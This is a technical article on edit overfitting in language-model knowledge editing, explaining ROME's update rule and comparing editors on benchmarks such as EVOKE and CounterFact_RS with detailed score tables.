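# Edit overfitting in language models

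## What a knowledge edit is and how it overfits

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained language model by adjusting a small part of its weights, the numbers set during training, instead of retraining the whole model. This is useful when the world changes after training ends or when the model has learned something false. One way an edit can fail is by overfitting, where the edited model gives the new answer to the intended question but also to other questions, especially ones about the same subject, where that answer makes no sense. For example, a model edited to name Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft might answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended.

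Most of the evidence comes from open models with roughly 1 to 20 billion weights, because editing requires direct access to the weights and the makers of the leading commercial systems do not release them. It is uncertain how far the results apply to much larger models.

### Facts as triples

Knowledge-editing researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Microsoft, founded by, Bill Gates). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with a new one, o*, called the edit target. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses the edit from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs as its running example.

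The new fact is deliberately false. Earlier test sets often proposed changes to which the model already assigned a high probability, which made editing look easier than it was. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, therefore compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 edits towards false answers that start out with low probability. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that false facts also make the effects of an edit easier to identify, because a false answer that appears afterwards clearly came from the edit and not from the training data.

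### How a transformer recalls a fact

These models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every token that might come next. To test for a fact, researchers write its subject and relation as an unfinished sentence, such as "Microsoft was founded by", and look at the probabilities of the possible continuations.

Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights that most editing papers use). Each layer adds two contributions to the vector. The first comes from attention, which copies information only from earlier tokens in the text. A layer has several attention heads, and each weights those tokens in its own way. The second comes from an MLP block, a small two-matrix network that transforms each token's vector separately.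 The model computes its prediction from the last token's vector after the final layer.

Experiments by Meng and colleagues suggest how a fact gets from a model's weights to its answer. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) on 1,000 factual statements and added random noise to the subject of each, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored single internal vectors to see which of them brought the answer back. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, and the MLP blocks at that position mattered much more than attention did.

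Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, instead stopped the last token of the prompt from drawing on earlier positions, a few layers at a time, in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Blocking access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking access to the words that express the relation lowered that probability by 35 to 45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. They also translated the vector at the last subject token into vocabulary words and found many related to the subject, such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark" for "Iron Man". When they switched off the early MLP blocks, the share of such words fell by about 88%.

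Recall has two main steps. Early and middle MLP blocks gather information about the subject at the last subject token. Later attention heads then pick out the attribute that matches the relation and carry it to the end of the prompt. Between these steps, the relation reaches the last token of the prompt, which Geva and colleagues count as a separate step. Recall usually takes this route, but probably not always, since attention visibly delivered the answer in 68.2% of the cases in GPT-2 XL.

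Because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the vector at "Microsoft" in "Microsoft was founded by" contains no information from "was founded by". The information the model gathers there therefore has to work for any prompt that begins with the same subject.

### The editors

In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) divide editing methods into those that change the model's weights and those that leave them unchanged, for instance by storing new facts in an external memory and adding them to the prompt. Work on edit overfitting has concentrated on methods that change the weights.

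The simplest of these methods is plain fine-tuning (FT), which trains the model on the edit sentence, usually updating a single layer, until the model gives the edit target a high probability. Norm-limited fine-tuning (FT-L) does the same but caps how far each weight may move by pulling weights back inside the limit after each training step.

MEND trains a second network on many sample edits to convert the raw adjustment that fine-tuning would make into a more targeted one. Training this network takes hours or days, but each edit then takes around a tenth of a second.

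Locate-then-edit methods build on the account of recall above. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced along with CounterFact, treats the second matrix of one middle-layer MLP block as a lookup table. The matrix's input vector at the last subject token is the key, and its output vector is the value stored under that key. ROME searches for a value that makes the model produce "Steve Jobs" and then changes the matrix just enough for Microsoft's key to retrieve it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J) and can insert thousands of facts at once. PMET is a variant of MEMIT that also takes the output of attention into account.

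AlphaEdit (2025) belongs to a newer group of editors designed to preserve what the model has already learned by "projecting updates onto subspaces deemed orthogonal to existing knowledge" (*Moir*, 2026). *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses the older MEMIT to represent the whole family.

Zhang and colleagues observe that FT, MEND, ROME and MEMIT are all designed to maximize the probability of the edit target after the edit prompt, and that they differ mainly in how they change the weights.

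### Why the older tests looked so good

CounterFact has three main measures of success. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the edit target a higher probability than the old object on the edit prompt. The paraphrase score is the same share for rewordings of that prompt. The neighbourhood score measures spillover to other subjects that share the old object. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the neighbours might be the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées, and the model passes if it still gives Paris a higher probability than Rome for them. A neighbour question is therefore a same-relation test, since it keeps the edited relation and changes the subject.

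On these measures, ROME seemed to avoid a trade-off that its rivals could not. When Meng and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-J, plain fine-tuning reached 100% efficacy but got nearly nine in ten neighbour questions wrong. FT-L preserved the neighbours but scored only 47.9% on paraphrases. ROME scored 99.9% for efficacy, 99.1% for paraphrases and 78.9% for neighbours. Even the unedited model scored only 83.0% on neighbours.

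Suppose an edit taught a model a much cruder rule, to answer "Steve Jobs" whenever the text mentions Microsoft. The model would pass the efficacy test. It would also pass the paraphrase test, because the rewordings keep the subject and change only how they express the relation, and the neighbourhood test, because none of those questions mentions Microsoft. A model could therefore score close to full marks by recognising the subject and ignoring the relation.

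The set lacks a same-subject test, which asks about the edited subject but a different relation. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) added one. GPT-J edited with ROME kept its near-perfect scores on the older tests, but it preferred the true answer to the edit target on only 11.9% of the same-subject questions, down from 79.7% before the edit. This result suggests that the crude rule, though exaggerated, is not far from how the edited model behaves.

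### The definition, and what the wrong answers look like

Zhang and colleagues named this failure edit overfitting in October 2024, in a paper for the ICLR 2025 conference. In their definition, a model overfits when an edit makes it more likely to produce the edit target in reply to questions that explicitly or implicitly contain the edited subject or relation, but whose correct answer is unrelated to the target. Overfitting is therefore a matter of degree, and a model can overfit even if the edit target does not become its most likely answer.

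The ROME paper had earlier used "overfitting" for almost the opposite problem, an edit that works on the exact wording of its prompt but fails on paraphrases. In the newer sense, the edited model also gives the new answer to prompts where it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the same cause as ordinary overfitting, a lot of optimisation on very few examples, which teaches the model to produce "Steve Jobs" in response to certain words rather than teaching it who founded a company.

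Overfitting is clearest when a question asks about a relation other than the edited one. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to New York, Wang and colleagues found completions such as "The color of Eiffel Tower is New York". A city is not a colour, so this answer is hard to explain as a reasonable inference from the new fact.

Overfitting has more opportunity to appear in multi-hop questions, which require the model to chain two facts. Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-J to place Bhamdoun, a town in Lebanon, in Portugal, and then asked for the capital of the country where Bhamdoun lies. The right answer after the edit is Lisbon, but the models edited with ROME and MEMIT both answered "Portugal". The ROME-edited model mentioned Lisbon as the capital of Portugal one sentence later, so it could produce the second fact but still answered with the edit target. The model edited by plain fine-tuning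 did worse, repeating "Portugal" over and over.

Here, however, the edit target is also a legitimate intermediate answer, and even an unedited model might stop there, so the edited model has to be compared with the unedited one. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that overfitting to the intermediate answer in GPT-J rose from 3.2% before editing to as much as 55.8% after ROME edits.

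The remaining type puts the edited fact before an unrelated question. Wang and colleagues describe an edited GPT-J that tends to put the pyramids in New York after reading a text that places the Eiffel Tower there. In the Microsoft case, the prompt would state that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft and then ask who founded Amazon. This prefixed-fact test needs the most caution, because a sentence about one founder makes even an unedited model more likely to repeat the name. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that the prefix lowered the neighbourhood score of unedited GPT-J from 83% to 63%, and that of the ROME-edited model from 79% to 33%. The edit therefore accounts for only the 26 percentage points by which the second drop exceeds the first.

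### Earlier sightings

Signs of the problem appeared with ROME. Meng and colleagues noticed that an edit could change what kind of thing the model treated the subject as, and called this "essence drift". Their update rule already included a term to limit this by keeping the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" (for example, "Microsoft is a") close to what they were before the edit.

The loss term did not always prevent essence drift. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Similarly, after FT-L changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus. GPT-J preserved the subject's identity better than the smaller GPT-2 XL. Essence drift is a broader concept than edit overfitting because the wrong text need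 not contain the edit target, but in both cases a change to one relation disturbs the others. Meng and colleagues thought essence drift was easier to spot by reading samples than to measure, and CounterFact included no score for it.

A year later Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues described "loud facts". They used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium (355 million weights) so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, and found that mentioning the Louvre was then enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Related words such as "Vatican" also became more likely. They said CounterFact had missed this because its neighbour prompts never mention the edited subject and its scores compare only the old object with the new one, so they don't capture a rise in any other word. Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact before each neighbour prompt and also measures the shift in the whole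 distribution of next-token probabilities.

Also in 2023, Yao and colleagues explicitly tested whether edits affected other relations of the edited subject, which the ROME paper had not done. For each of 804 CounterFact edits, they took an unrelated attribute of the subject from the Wikidata database and had GPT-4 write a question about it. For an edit that made the basketball player Grant Hill a soccer player, the question was which country he represented. On GPT-J, ROME scored 78.9% and MEMIT 86.8%. Yao and colleagues concluded that editing methods changed the target attribute and left the others intact. They found the serious weakness on the prefixed prompts.

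That verdict is hard to reconcile with the 11.9% that Wang and colleagues later reported for the same editor on the same model. Differences in the form of the tests may explain part of the gap. Yao and colleagues asked full questions and counted a success when the edit left the answer unchanged, while Wang and colleagues used unfinished statements and compared the probability of the true object with that of the edit target. An unfinished statement about the Eiffel Tower is much more similar to the prompt that the editor optimised than a question about Grant Hill's national team is.

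## What the update rule predicts

Yao and colleagues found that ROME edits mostly leave a subject's other facts intact, but Wang and colleagues found that they don't. ROME's update rule gives a separate reason to expect damage, because the change to the weights depends far more on the subject than on the relation. This dependence comes from how ROME finds a value and then writes it into the weights.

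### Finding the value

The search leaves the weights alone. Meng and colleagues run the edit prompt through the model, replace the output of one MLP block at the last subject token with a trial vector z, and let the later layers compute a prediction from it. Gradient descent then adjusts z to minimise this loss:

L(z) = averageⱼ [ −log P_z(o* | xⱼ + p) ] + λ · KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

In the first term, p is the edit prompt ("Microsoft was founded by"), o* is the edit target ("Steve Jobs"), and P_z is the probability the model assigns while z is in place. Each xⱼ is a short random text placed before the prompt, so that the value works in more than one context. Meng and colleagues use twenty of these texts, each five or ten tokens long. The term shrinks as "Steve Jobs" becomes more probable.

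The second term penalizes essence drift. Here p′ is "Microsoft is a", and the KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions after those words have moved from the unedited model's. λ sets the weight of the penalty. The best z becomes v*.

The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05. A loss that low means the model gives the edit target a probability of about 95% or more, since e^(−0.05) is about 0.95.

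### Writing the value into the weights

The second step changes W, the second matrix of the same MLP block. The key k* is the matrix's input vector at the last subject token, again averaged over random prefixes. W already maps a great many other keys, collected in a matrix K, to their values, collected in V. ROME looks for the new matrix Ŵ that maps k* exactly to v* and otherwise keeps ŴK as close as possible to V in squared error. This problem has an exact solution:

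Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The difference v* − Wk* is the shift the edit needs, from the value W currently returns for Microsoft to the new one. C is KKᵀ, a matrix that records how strongly keys vary in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys in Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the change along directions that many other keys use. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so Λ times that row gives a full matrix. This change has rank one, so for any input vector, the output moves only along the direction Λ.

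Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, used this formula to work out what a series of edits does to every other key. For one edit and some other key k, their result reduces to:

Ŵk = Wk + ρ · (v* − Wk*), where ρ = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Every key receives the same shift, multiplied by its overlap ρ with the edited key k*. The overlap is 1 for k* itself and 0 for a key that is at right angles to k* after C⁻¹ rescales the directions.

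### One key for every relation

The vectors at "Microsoft" contain no information from the words that follow, so the prompts "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft is headquartered in" produce the same key there, and the edited matrix returns the same value for both.

In a toy example, each key has two numbers and C is the identity matrix, so ρ is the dot product of the two keys divided by the squared length of k*. Microsoft's key is (1, 0) and Amazon's is (0.1, 0.995). Suppose the edit requires a shift of (−3, 5), which subtracts 3 from a component that favours Bill Gates and adds 5 to one that favours Steve Jobs.

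| Prompt | Key at the subject | Overlap ρ | Shift received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft was founded by | (1, 0) | 1 | (−3, 5) |
| Microsoft is headquartered in | (1, 0) | 1 | (−3, 5) |
| Amazon was founded by | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.1 | (−0.3, 0.5) |

The edited subject gets the whole shift under every relation, and the other subject gets a tenth of it. MEMIT and PMET read their keys at the same position, so the same argument applies to them.

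Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, demonstrated that edits to the same subject share a key. They wrote 100 false facts about one subject, John Smith, and made a second set with the same relations and objects but a different subject for each fact. If the key depends only on the subject and the text before it, MEMIT has to map John Smith's key to many values, which no matrix can do. MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with two same-subject edits in a batch and fell below 50% at ten. With 100 edits in GPT-J, it was 27% for the single subject and 100% for the distinct subjects. Norm-limited fine-tuning, which doesn't rely on a subject key, scored 52% for the single subject and 47% for the distinct ones.

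### Why a shared key is not enough

This argument alone does not explain edit overfitting, because an unedited model also has one key and one value for Microsoft, and it can still name Bill Gates as the founder and Redmond as the headquarters. Later attention heads select the attribute that fits the relation.

A single edited value, too, can evidently hold several answers that the later layers tell apart. Dong and colleagues' method, MEMIT-Merge, searches for one value that satisfies all the new facts about a subject at once. With 100 facts about John Smith, it raised success from 27% to 51% in GPT-J and from 38% to 71% in Llama-3-8B. In smaller batches, it stayed above 90% where MEMIT had dropped to about half.

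So the leak in the toy example requires both a shared key and a value v* that favours Steve Jobs so strongly that the later layers produce his name whatever the relation is.

The search is likely to find a value that yields "Steve Jobs" under every relation, because the loss is just as low for that value as for one that yields "Steve Jobs" only when the prompt is about founding. No term in the loss rewards "Redmond" after "Microsoft is headquartered in". The search also makes the new fact much stronger than an ordinary one. In a sample of facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, Meng and colleagues found that it gave the right object an average probability of 27.0%. After ROME edits to the same model, the probability of the edit target exceeded that of the old object by an average of 97.9 percentage points.

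In *Causal Path Alignment*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trace the fault to the search for v* rather than to the rank-one write. They examined 100 edits in GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B. Early in the search, the gradients were strong at both the last subject token and the last relation token, so the relation could have helped shape the result. But in the edited models, the causal effect of the MLP outputs had grown far more at the subject than at the relation, which they call a "subject-dominant shortcut". When they replaced only the search and kept the rank-one write, the edits leaked much less.

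### Prompts that put the relation first

In "The founder of Microsoft is", the relation comes before the subject, so the key at "Microsoft" can contain some information about founding. Another prompt about Microsoft in this form, such as "In which city is Microsoft based?", should therefore receive less than the full shift.

A different prompt about the same subject probably receives almost as much of the shift. ROME averages k* over random prefixes so that the edit will work regardless of the preceding text. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) compared keys for the same subject across statements, questions and instructions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was between 0.88 and 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B and at least 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the toy example, a similarity of 0.9 between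 keys of equal length would pass on nine-tenths of the shift.

That estimate is rough because the real overlap also depends on C, and because the comparison changed the form of the question but not the fact, so a different relation might move the key further. Word order may still partly explain why Yao and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues, since unfinished statements usually begin with the subject and full questions usually don't.

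### What the KL penalty protects

The penalty in ROME's loss is the only term that concerns anything besides the edited fact, and it covers a single prompt, "Microsoft is a". The model normally continues this prompt with a word like "company" or "software". "Steve Jobs" would be ungrammatical there, so a value could make his name more likely under many other relations while barely changing the predictions that the penalty measures. The loss has no separate term to preserve predictions about Microsoft's headquarters, products or founding date.

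The weight of the penalty, λ, also differs greatly between implementations. Meng and colleagues report a value of 100 for ROME, while *Beyond the Covariance Trap* uses the MEMIT-Merge default of 0.0625.

### How far an edit reaches other subjects

Whether an edit to Microsoft also changes Amazon depends on how close the overlap between real keys is to the toy example's 0.1. Hu and colleagues calculated the overlap ρ between pairs of facts in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most values were very close to zero, but a few pairs overlapped strongly. Overlaps were smaller in larger models. Small overlaps can still add up over many edits, and Hu and colleagues blame this build-up for the collapse of models after dozens or hundreds of ROME or MEMIT edits.

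*Beyond the Covariance Trap* reports similarities consistent with this, although it compares the keys directly, without rescaling by C. Keys of different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B, and near zero in Qwen2.5-14B. These low similarities fit ROME's good scores on CounterFact's neighbour questions.

Similar names are an exception. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a similarity of about 0.5. After an edit credited Elon Musk with releasing the iPhone 16, the model also credited him or his company with the iPhone 11. This happened with MEMIT-Merge, which uses C, and with an editor that leaves C out. This is only one example, but the formula predicts this failure when two subjects have overlapping keys.

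### Why single edits survive rewording

The editor without C is RoSE, which Liu, Si and colleagues designed to address a problem with MEMIT-Merge. After MEMIT-Merge edited several facts about one subject together, a model could complete the original statements but often failed when the same facts came up in a question or an instruction.

They explain this with two distances. The tolerance radius is how much random noise v* can absorb before the model stops reliably producing the target on the edit prompt. The activation deviation is how much the edit's contribution to the matrix output changes when a question or instruction replaces the statement. In Qwen2.5-7B, the tolerance radius averaged 92.9 for a single edit and 23.3 for joint edits, while the deviation for joint edits was 26.1. A single edit can therefore easily tolerate changes of wording, but these changes slightly exceed what a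 joint edit can tolerate.

Liu, Si and colleagues attribute the smaller radius to the number of facts that one vector has to encode. The gradients for different relations of a subject were nearly at right angles, so improving one fact barely helped the others. They attribute the deviation to C⁻¹, which can magnify small differences between keys. RoSE replaces C with the identity matrix and averages the gradients over eight phrasings of each relation. On questions phrased as instructions, its success rate in Qwen2.5-7B was 86.7%, compared with 75.5% for MEMIT-Merge, with almost no change on unrelated facts.

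The mathematical case against C has a gap, because it assumes that the difference between two phrasings' keys is at right angles to the edited key after rescaling by C⁻¹. In that case the update would not respond to the difference, and the deviation would be close to zero, not large. The measurements are better evidence. Replacing C with the identity matrix lowered the deviation from 26.1 to 17.4 in Qwen2.5-7B, which is below the tolerance radius. In Llama-3.1-8B the deviation fell only from 2.6 to 2.2, still above the radius of 1.7.

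The wide tolerance of single edits matters most for edit overfitting. Liu, Si and colleagues think these edits survive rewording because the model has become strongly inclined to give the new answer whenever the subject appears. If they are right, ROME's high paraphrase scores and its errors on other relations have the same cause. But they measured tolerance only on the edit prompt, so its extension to other relations is inferred.

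### Why fine-tuning should also leak along the relation

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model produces the edit target when given the whole prompt. Every token in the prompt contributes to the adjustment, and no separate step picks out the subject.

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, show that the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term for each token. Each term pairs the token's input vector xᵢ with an error signal δᵢ, which indicates how the output at that token should change to reduce the loss. After one plain gradient step with learning rate η, the matrix's output for a new input x changes by:

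−η · Σᵢ (xᵢ · x) δᵢ

Each xᵢ acts as a key, and the update has a large effect wherever a new input contains a vector similar to one of the keys. ROME's update has one key, taken at "Microsoft". The fine-tuning update also has keys at "founded" and "by", so it affects "Amazon was founded by", which has similar vectors at those words. Katz and colleagues also found that the embedding of the target token dominates the error signal at the start of the backward pass, so the change tends to push the output towards "Steve Jobs".

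The relation should matter even more in later layers. In the last layer, only the edit prompt's final token, "by", receives an error signal, because the loss depends on the prediction made there. The fine-tuning baseline of Meng and colleagues changes layer 21 of GPT-J's 28 layers, where earlier tokens still contribute but much of the computation is already done. At this layer, the vector at "by" also contains information about Microsoft, which should limit the leak without removing it. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and rescales them, so the formula shows where the change goes but not its size.

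MEND starts from the same gradient, so it should leak in both directions unless its second network has learned to remove the terms for the relation. FT-L caps the change to each weight, so it should leak less, but the cap may also weaken the edit. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute the behaviour of fine-tuning and MEND to fitting the entire prompt to the target.

### What to look for in the benchmarks

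If this account is right, tests of edited models should show the following:

- ROME and MEMIT should make the edit target much more likely on same-subject tests and hardly more likely on same-relation tests, except where the other subject has a similar name.
- Plain fine-tuning and MEND should raise it on both kinds of test.
- On a prefixed-fact test, a ROME edit should interfere even though the question is about Amazon, because the prefix contains "Microsoft" and later attention heads can read the edited value there.
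- A prompt that never mentions Microsoft, such as "Steve Jobs founded the company", should be almost unaffected by a ROME edit. Meng and colleagues note that ROME stores a fact in one direction only, so the reverse statement needs an edit of its own.
- Changes to the search for v*, such as stopping it at a lower probability or including other relations in the loss, should reduce errors on same-subject tests even if the rank-one formula stays the same.

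## Benchmarks that count the new answer where it is wrong

In 2024 and early 2025, three research groups published tests with questions about the edited subject's other attributes, which CounterFact does not cover. All three found that ROME makes models much worse at answering these questions. But the share of questions on which GPT-J still prefers the reference answer after a ROME edit ranges from 6.8% in one test to 48.5% in another. Much of this spread probably comes from how each group chose the answer it compared with the edit target.

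### EVOKE's edits and questions

Zhang and colleagues took the 1,489 edits in their benchmark, EVOKE, from CounterFact and RippleEdits. Cohen, Biran and colleagues made RippleEdits to test how an edit affects related facts. All the edits in EVOKE install false answers. For example, one changes the musician Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia.

Two recall tasks check whether the edit worked. Four overfit tasks use questions to which "Philadelphia" is the wrong answer.

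| Task | Prompt | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Spike Hughes originates from | Philadelphia |
| Paraphrase | Spike Hughes is native to | Philadelphia |
| Same-subject | The profession of Spike Hughes is | musician |
| Same-relation | Max Mosley originates from | London |
| Multi-hop | What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from? | cheesesteaks |
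| Prefixed-fact | Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from | London |

The same-relation prompts are CounterFact's neighbour prompts, and the same-subject questions come from RippleEdits.

The multi-hop questions come from an earlier set by Yao and colleagues, which did not include the answers from before the edit. Zhang and colleagues generated those answers with GPT-4o and checked that unedited GPT-J could recall them. They also reworded questions that revealed the expected type of answer, because an unedited model could sometimes guess the new answer from the wording alone.

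EVOKE has 10,310 same-relation prompts and 822 multi-hop questions, but only 458 same-subject questions. These totals are consistent with 1,031 CounterFact edits with ten same-relation prompts each, plus 458 RippleEdits edits with one same-subject question each. If the set is divided this way, the same-relation and same-subject tests cover different edits, so their results are less directly comparable than the Spike Hughes example suggests.

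### The scores

Zhang and colleagues record the probability that the model gives to the edit target and to the correct answer, and report three main scores:

- DP ("direct probability") is the average probability of the edit target.
- CAP ("correct answer probability") is the average probability of the correct answer.
- EOS ("editing overfit score") is the share of questions on which the correct answer has a higher probability than the edit target.

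A high EOS therefore means less overfitting, despite the name. The paper's formula and tables follow the definition above, although some of its sentences read as if a high score meant more overfitting. The unedited models also have the highest EOS on every overfit task, which makes sense only if higher is better.

### Which questions each editor disturbs

The table shows DP and EOS for GPT-J, in percent. The last column gives the paraphrase score.

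| Editor | Same-subject (DP / EOS) | Same-relation (DP / EOS) | Multi-hop (DP / EOS) | Prefixed-fact (DP / EOS) | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 / 80.35 | 0.31 / 84.28 | 0.27 / 94.16 | 4.60 / 64.81 | 15.47 |
| ROME | 54.15 / 6.77 | 2.51 / 79.64 | 41.03 / 34.91 | 26.13 / 32.57 | 99.27 |
| MEMIT | 33.45 / 17.69 | 0.95 / 82.14 | 25.80 / 50.49 | 18.30 / 39.32 | 95.23 |
| FT | – | 56.46 / 9.74 | 42.51 / 25.55 | 77.43 / 4.58 | 97.73 |
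| MEND | 12.09 / 33.84 | 13.33 / 53.09 | 3.94 / 84.43 | 36.31 / 29.40 | 54.17 |
| FT-L | 0.93 / 77.07 | 1.40 / 80.24 | 3.28 / 85.77 | 7.05 / 56.30 | 45.44 |

The table omits the same-subject result for plain fine-tuning because the columns in that row of the paper look misprinted.

As expected from its update rule, ROME raises the probability of the edit target much more on same-subject questions than on same-relation questions. On same-subject questions, the average probability rises from under 1% to 54%, and the model prefers the correct answer on only 31 of the 458 questions. On same-relation questions, it rises by about two percentage points. MEMIT shows the same pattern in a milder form on GPT-J. On Llama-2-7B, however, MEMIT raises the target's probability on same-subject questions more than ROME does, from 0.74% to 39.09% compared with 21.82%, so neither editor is reliably safer.

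Plain fine-tuning and MEND both raise the target's probability on questions that share the edit's subject and on questions that share its relation. On Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning raises it from 0.74% to 9.74% on same-subject questions and from 1.18% to 23.12% on same-relation questions. Fine-tuning also has a larger effect on same-relation questions on GPT-2 XL. MEND affects both kinds of question about equally on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, so its second network has evidently not learned to remove the part of the update that belongs to the relation.

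An edit can both help and harm a model's answers to multi-hop questions. On GPT-J, ROME raises the average probability of the correct new answer from 5.20% to 17.96%, which suggests that the edited model can sometimes reason from the new fact. But the probability of the edit target rises far more, and the target becomes more likely than the correct answer on about two-thirds of the questions.

On the prefixed-fact test, the size of the effect depends on the model. On GPT-J, a ROME edit raises the edit target's average probability from 4.60% to 26.13%. On Llama-2-7B, the probability is already 16.42% before the edit and rises only to 22.80%, so most of the interference there comes from the prefix itself.

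FT-L's scores are close to those of the unedited model on most of the tests, but this is weak evidence that its edits are well targeted, because it scores only 45.44% on paraphrases. An edit that often fails to affect answers to rewordings of the same question is unlikely to affect answers to other questions. On Llama-2-7B, FT-L's paraphrase score is 21.53%, compared with 15.08% for the unedited model.

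A low paraphrase score does not guarantee low leakage either. MEND scores only 54.17% on paraphrases, yet it leaks substantially.

### CounterFact_RS and its opposite names

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, added a same-subject test to CounterFact. Later work calls the extended set CounterFact_RS. They sorted the edited subjects into people, places, organisations and products. They hand-wrote prompts for each group, using relations that never appear in CounterFact, such as "plays for the club called" for the footballer Lionel Messi.

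The reference answer is the unedited model's top prediction, which for Messi is FC Barcelona. The score is the percentage of prompts for which the edited model assigns a higher probability to this answer than to the edit target. An unedited model therefore scores 100%, whether or not its answers are true.

CounterFact_RS and EVOKE use the same two test names with opposite meanings. EVOKE names each test after the part of the fact that stays the same, while CounterFact_RS names it after the part that changes.

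| Test | EVOKE | CounterFact_RS | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-subject | Subject Specificity | Relation Specificity | Relation Score |
| Same-relation | Relation Specificity | Subject Specificity | Neighborhood Score |
| Prefixed-fact | Prefix Distraction | – | Distract Neighborhood Score |

A reader who compares "relation specificity" across papers may therefore conclude that ROME nearly solves a problem that it handles badly. Both conventions remain in use. Of two 2026 papers, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* follows EVOKE and *Causal Path Alignment* follows CounterFact_RS. RippleEdits uses "relation specificity" in the CounterFact_RS sense.

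On the same-subject test in CounterFact_RS, ROME scored 41.1% on GPT-2 XL, 48.5% on GPT-J and 53.6% on Llama-2-7B. In roughly half of the cases, the edited model ranked the edit target above the answer that was its first choice before the edit. MEMIT did somewhat better on GPT-2 XL, at 61.3%.

In *Causal Path Alignment*, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 2,000 edits. ROME scored 45.7% on GPT-2 XL and 52.8% on GPT-J, about four points above the earlier scores, so small differences between papers mean little. Among newer models, ROME scored 70.7% on Qwen2.5-7B but only 56.9% on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, while MEMIT scored 64.7% and 66.7%, respectively.

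AlphaEdit did not fix the problem. It scored 41.2% on GPT-2 XL, 60.4% on GPT-J and 65.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, where it did worse than ROME. AlphaEdit is designed to protect existing knowledge, but it can do little to protect other facts about the edited subject, because they share the key that the edit has to change.

### Why the tests disagree about MEND

The results for MEND show how much a same-subject score depends on the reference answer. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested MEND on GPT-J, and their edits seem to have been about equally strong. Efficacy was 97% in both papers, paraphrase scores were 51% and 54%, and same-relation scores were 54% and 53%. But MEND scored 99.2% on the same-subject test in CounterFact_RS and 33.84% on the one in EVOKE.

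EVOKE's average probabilities suggest an explanation. MEND hardly changed the probability of the correct answer, which was 6.95% before the edit and 6.80% after it. But it raised the probability of the edit target from 0.63% to 12.09%, enough to exceed that of many correct answers. In CounterFact_RS, the reference answer is the model's own top prediction, which usually has a probability above 12%, so a similar increase would rarely make the edit target more likely than the reference answer.

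EVOKE is therefore sensitive to weak leaks, and CounterFact_RS registers mainly strong ones. ROME does badly on both.

### The tests by Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues took 1,683 facts in equal shares from CounterFact and a set of false edits about popular Wikipedia subjects. They used GPT-4 to remove test questions whose answers the edit might reasonably change. For example, if an edit makes the chemist Carl Bosch a citizen of Canada instead of Germany, a model might reasonably change his birthplace too, so a question about his birthplace would not be a fair test. A question about his gender would be fair, because that answer should stay the same.

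The table shows the share of same-subject questions on which each model gave the true answer a higher probability than the edit target.

| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 85.66 | 19.28 | 22.18 | 28.67 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 79.73 | 11.94 | 25.78 | 27.68 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 92.66 | 29.38 | 17.44 | 19.84 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 94.92 | 34.89 | 15.89 | 43.22 |
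| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 83.76 | 15.11 | 35.24 | 12.29 |

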